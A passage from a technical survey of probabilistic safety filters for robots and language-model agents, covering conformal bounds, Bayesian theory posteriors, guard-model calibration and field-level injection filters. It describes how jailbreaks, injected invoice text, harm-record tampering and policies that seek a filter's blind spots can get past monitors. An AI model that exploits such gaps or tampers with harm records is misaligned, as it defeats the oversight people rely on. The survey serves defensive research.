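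In the hardest test, SafeDiffCon had to steer smoke through a target opening in a simulated fluid while letting no more than 10% of it enter a hazardous region. More than half of the training examples exceeded this limit. SafeDiffCon never did, while the four methods it was compared with exceeded it in 8% to 88% of cases. Without the conformal margin, SafeDiffCon exceeded the limit in 12% of cases, but adding the margin reduced the share of smoke reaching the target from 64% to 35%. In a simulated fusion reactor, SafeDiffCon and three other methods stayed within the safety limit every time.

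### What each remedy must know in advance

| Remedy | Needed in advance | Does it cover a policy that seeks the filter's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Wider radius | A safe first radius, and a limit on how strongly other agents react to a policy change | Yes, if the change in policy is within the allowance |
| Capped probabilities | A safe policy, and the probability of each action under both policies | Yes, on average, if situations keep the same distribution and the chosen cap is stable |
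| Bounds by region | A limit on how fast the error distribution changes between nearby states, and data from every region | Yes, within regions that have enough data |
| Recalibration during fine-tuning | How much more likely the new model is to generate each calibration case | No, because the weights are approximate and training may make them wrong |

Three of the remedies can cover an adversarial policy because their proofs assume the worst case within some limit, whatever the policy's objective. This requires keeping the calibration data out of training, or the policy could learn where those data happen to understate the risk. None of the remedies protects a system whose policy can change without limit between calibrations. The Gaussian-process bounds from safe exploration hold however the system chooses its data, but they need a bound on the norm of the unknown function.

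Afrin and Shihab rely on the same condition. Their bound still holds if each new candidate depends on earlier scores, as long as the errors remain calibrated given all the information from the search so far. They state that this condition can fail when a policy trains together with its evaluator, and that their result does not cover this case.

None of the main tests of the four remedies trained a policy specifically to find hazards that a filter misses. A direct test would reward a task policy for reaching unsafe states while the filter is on, and track the miss rate during training. If the miss rate rose while the uncertainty estimate stayed low, recalibrating on data from the original policy would not reveal the problem.

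## Do these methods carry over to agents that act through language and software?

Language model agents now send emails, run commands and make payments. A safety filter can check these actions before execution, as it does a robot's. Conformal prediction transfers fairly easily because it needs only a score and recorded cases. Methods that depend on distance, such as SafeOpt's limit on slope or Cao and Bansal's ball around a predicted latent state, are harder to adapt.

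### Distances, labels and cases

If a robot arm moves a millimetre too far, it usually ends up in a similar state. But in software, one wrong digit in an account number can send money to a stranger, while rewriting a whole email may change nothing important. A filter can measure the distance between the latent representations of two texts, but a small distance does not guarantee a similar outcome. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a filter for agents that operate phone apps. Their risk model worked worse when it was given only the screen and not the proposed tap, because it could not distinguish a harmless "Cancel" from a neighbouring "Confirm Transfer".

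Harm from these agents is also harder to label. A camera shows whether a Jenga tower has fallen, but whether a message reveals too much depends on what the user wanted and who will read it. Feng and colleagues labelled each step using only the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, so the labels can miss harm that nobody could foresee from the screen.

Finally, the same agent may book flights and edit databases. As in Mootz and colleagues' maze, a low average error rate across these tasks can hide a much higher rate for one of them.

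### A posterior over theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a filter that needs no distance between actions. It considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory $\tau$ assigns probabilities to observations and to harm from each action. After seeing data $D$, the filter updates its belief in each theory:

$$
P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)
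$$

Bengio and colleagues look for the most pessimistic theory among the plausible ones. Averaging the predicted harm over all theories could approve a dangerous action if the correct theory has little weight. Trusting the most pessimistic theory of all would be safe but block almost every action.

Their first result assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. It also assumes that the true theory, $\tau^*$, belongs to a finite or countable list of distinct theories and has a prior probability above zero. The posterior then almost surely concentrates on $\tau^*$, so after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability predicted by the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. The result does not establish how many observations are enough.

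An agent's own actions break the assumption of independence, so the second result does without it. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps the $n$-th one if

$$
P(\tau_n \mid D) \ \ge\ \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D)
$$

Let $\mathcal T_\alpha$ be the set of theories that remain. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action $a$,

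$$
P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*, D) \ \le\ \max_{\tau \in \mathcal T_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau, D)
$$

The filter rejects an action if the right-hand side exceeds a chosen limit. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If it never grows that much, the true theory's posterior stays at or above $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$. Since the sum in the rule is at most 1, the true theory then stays in the set.

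### Three theories about a folder

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of old files, and the filter assigns a prior of one third to each of three theories. The filter also has logs of the folder's use, which are more probable under some theories than others.

| Theory | Probability of these logs | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program uses the folder | 45% | 90% | 1% |
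| A monthly program reads it | 4% | 8% | 30% |
| It holds the only copy of customer records | 1% | 2% | 90% |

The average probability of harm is 5.1%, so a filter that used the average with a limit of 10% would approve the deletion. Under the first result, the monthly-program theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability, 0.024, so the estimate is that theory's harm probability, 30%. Under the second result, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. With $\alpha = 0.016$, all three theories remain and the bound is 90%. With 80% confidence and $\alpha = 0.06$, the customer-records theory drops out and the bound falls to 30%. Both cautious rules reject the deletion because these values exceed the 10% limit.

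A second, independent batch of logs with the same probabilities would raise the first theory's posterior to 99.2%. At $\alpha = 0.016$ the filter would then exclude the other two theories, and the bound would fall to 1%. If the folder did hold the only copy of the records, the filter would miss the hazard. The theorem limits the chance of ever excluding the true theory to 5%. This guarantee does not apply if the true theory is missing from the list, for example if a script repeats every deletion on another server.

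Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data as long as the recording works, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the filter very probably keeps both theories. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the filter can reject the first attempt to tamper.

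### Computing the posterior

Ten yes-or-no facts about the world give 1,024 possible theories, but 300 give more than $10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior and to find cautious theories quickly. They list this as an open problem, along with turning natural-language descriptions of harm into probabilities and correcting for the network's errors. An agent might also learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

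They tested the filter on a simulated game small enough for exact calculation. An agent chose among ten actions whose average rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, and a reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the episode. The filter rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, but rejected few when it was close to 1, and explosions were then frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over theories. With a uniform prior over the 1,024 combinations of hidden values, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005, which is in the very cautious range. When the limit was a 10% risk per action, even a filter that knew the true theory allowed many explosions, because 25 actions with that risk would lead to an explosion in 93% of episodes.

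LawZero, a research organisation whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, has since developed the idea into Scientist AI, a system trained only to estimate probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defines a filter that withholds a prediction if it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. With a threshold of 1, the filter would withhold a prediction once its risk of harm reached 2.7% if abstaining carried a 1% risk, but only once it reached 23% if abstaining carried a 10% risk. The paper notes that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

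Such a system has to give consistent answers. In the folder example, a model might put the risk at 2% if asked directly, while its probabilities for the three theories imply 5.1%. With a limit of 4%, the decision would depend on which estimate the filter used. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models avoid this inconsistency without special training, and cites earlier evidence that their probabilities violate even simpler rules. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that Scientist AI would also need independent verification and operational controls.

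### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction avoids the problem of listing theories. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of it to robots that plan with a language model. If a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it should ask which is meant. The paper's method, KnowNo, has the language model write four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and reads off the probability the model gives to each. It keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated threshold. If only one remains, the robot executes it, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

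The nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability of the correct option. Suppose calibration sets the cutoff so that the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks for help. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and chose a cutoff strict enough to give 99% confidence of reaching the target success rate with that particular calibration set.

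For tasks with several steps, they score a whole run by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option. In the calibration runs, every step followed only correct actions. In use, a person supplies the correct action whenever the robot asks, so a run resembles the calibration runs until the first uncorrected mistake. That mistake already counts as a failure. This avoids the distribution shift that a filter's own interventions can cause, if the person always answers correctly.

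In 50 runs of sorting toy food with a real arm, the target was 75%. The plans were correct in 76% of runs, and the robot completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of runs. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee assumes the robot can carry out a correct plan.

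With GPT-3.5, a worse language model, the robot's rate of asking for help rose from 67% to 86%, although its plans still met the target. GPT-3.5 favoured the last two options whatever they contained. *LBAP* (2024) builds on KnowNo by also checking whether each action is feasible, so that the model's confidence better matches actual success.

### Are safety classifiers calibrated?

KnowNo limits wrong plans, which are not always harmful. Developers often detect harm in text with a guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured the average gap between such models' confidence and their accuracy, and found that it varied considerably between models on harmful requests.

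The paper also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Under these attacks, the guard models were generally worse calibrated when classifying prompts than when classifying responses. A likely reason is that the attacker disguises the prompt, while a harmful response still has to contain the harmful content.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. The F1 score of one guard model, Aegis-Guard-D, ranged from 31% to 89% across ten response models. (F1 combines the share of harmful responses detected with the share of flagged responses that are harmful.) Replacing the model being filtered may therefore make an unchanged filter much less reliable.

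A conformal threshold does not need calibrated probabilities. But if it is set using ordinary prompts, its guarantee does not cover jailbreaks, because attackers choose them to differ from ordinary prompts.

### Thresholds for taps and tool calls

CORA gives every proposed tap or text entry a risk score $s$ and executes the action if $s \le \tau$. It chooses the highest threshold $\tau$ for which

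$$
\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\,\mathbf 1[s_i \le \tau] + 1\Big) \le \alpha
$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if calibration action $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. This is conformal risk control, a version of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. With 1,075 calibration actions and a budget of 5%, as in one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful actions.

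The bound applies to the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. A 1% budget therefore does not ensure that at most 1% of executed actions are harmful, although Feng and colleagues describe it that way. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the filter executes 100, a 1% budget allows 10 of those 100 to be harmful, or 10%. If fewer than 1% of proposals are harmful, the filter can meet the budget by accepting everything.

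On 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, CORA had an F1 score of 85% for deciding when to intervene, compared with 40% for AutoGLM, an unfiltered phone agent. But CORA's rate of harmful actions was higher, at 4.4% compared with 3.6%. On ordinary tasks, it intervened needlessly at only 0.4% of steps. On MobileRisk, a separate public benchmark, it detected 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

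CORA can adapt to new conditions by weighting calibration cases according to how often the user opens each app, using the method of Tibshirani and colleagues. The weights do not help if a redesigned app responds differently to the same tap.

A single tool call can also contain both harmless and dangerous parts. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, consider an agent that reads an invoice in which hidden text replaces the payee's account number. An email may influence the wording of a reply, but it should not determine where money goes. Their filter scores each field in the call by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request, and calibrates a separate threshold for each role, such as target, credential or content.

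In their data, about 12% of fields were targets, such as recipients and accounts. If all violations occur in target fields, a 1% limit across all fields allows a violation rate of about 8% in the targets. On one benchmark, a filter with an overall limit of 10% had a violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

The calibration sets contained no more than 22 credentials, too few for a separate 1% limit, so Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with other high-risk roles. With a 1% limit for targets, violations stayed at or below 0.3%, but the utility score was only 9–15%. That comparison used a score computed from the attacker's intended text, which a real filter would not have.

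Rahman and colleagues also tested attackers who wrote several prompts and used the one hardest to detect. This exploits the filter's misses in the same way as a policy that picks the best accepted action. The method stayed within its budgets in tests with these attacks, unfamiliar tools and gradual drift. They treat these results as measurements and claim a guarantee only if the cases are exchangeable or someone recalibrates.

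*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) drops assumptions about the data and controls risk in the long run instead. As with adaptive conformal inference, a limit on average risk may offer little protection if a single command can delete a company's records.

### Predicting effects before execution

A language model can also serve as a world model by describing what an action would lead to. SafePred uses such predictions to block risky steps and change plans. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such filters work for the reasons their designers assume. It compares agents without predictions, agents that could consult predictions, and agents with a filter that blocked actions when it predicted a violation. The table shows scores out of 100 for office-type software tasks.

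| Agent's language model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, with blocking | Completion, no prediction | Completion, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety for all four models but required about six times as much text processing per task. Offering predictions without blocking lowered the safety score for two of them. In simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM.

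Because most actions are harmless, the predictions were often accurate overall even though they missed many risky cases. Predictions of risk also became much worse further into the future. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so those gains cannot have come from accurate predictions. An agent may act more carefully simply because something makes it reconsider. Even when predictions were verified in a sandbox, agents committed violations later in the task.

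### From one set of problems to another

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coverage a language model loses on unfamiliar tasks. C-GRPO is a training method, not a safety filter. It generates several answers to each problem and uses conformal thresholds to decide when it has enough answers. The nonconformity score is high if the correct answer is rare among those generated, and coverage is the share of problems whose score stays within the threshold.

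One study trained and calibrated a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88%, and then tested it on other datasets.

| Test problems | Estimated distance from GSM8K | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 (mixed mathematics) | 0.15 | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 70.4% |

The error rate rose from 12% to 30%, but coverage stayed above the minimum that the total variation bound implies. Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distances from a few features, such as solve rates and shared vocabulary, so the true distances may be larger.

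Training also changes the model, so C-GRPO recalibrates every 50 steps with fresh answers to the same 200 problems. With recalibration, coverage was never more than 0.2 percentage points below its target at any checkpoint. The proof does not fully apply to these tests, because the target and the thresholds were chosen using the same data. The method also chooses among five possible answer counts, each with its own threshold. If each has a 12% error rate, the chance of stopping on a wrong answer could in theory reach 60%.

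By the end of training, the model generated an average of 18.2 answers per problem without recalibration, compared with 10.4 with it. The old thresholds were too cautious because the model had improved, so they only wasted computation. If an agent instead learned to find actions that its safety filter misses, the old threshold would be too permissive.

Recalibrating was relatively easy here because a program can check mathematical answers. A safety filter needs new labels whenever the agent starts proposing different actions. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step cases. At that rate, labelling 200 new cases at each of six checkpoints would take 12 hours, and a strict limit on missed hazards would need many more cases.
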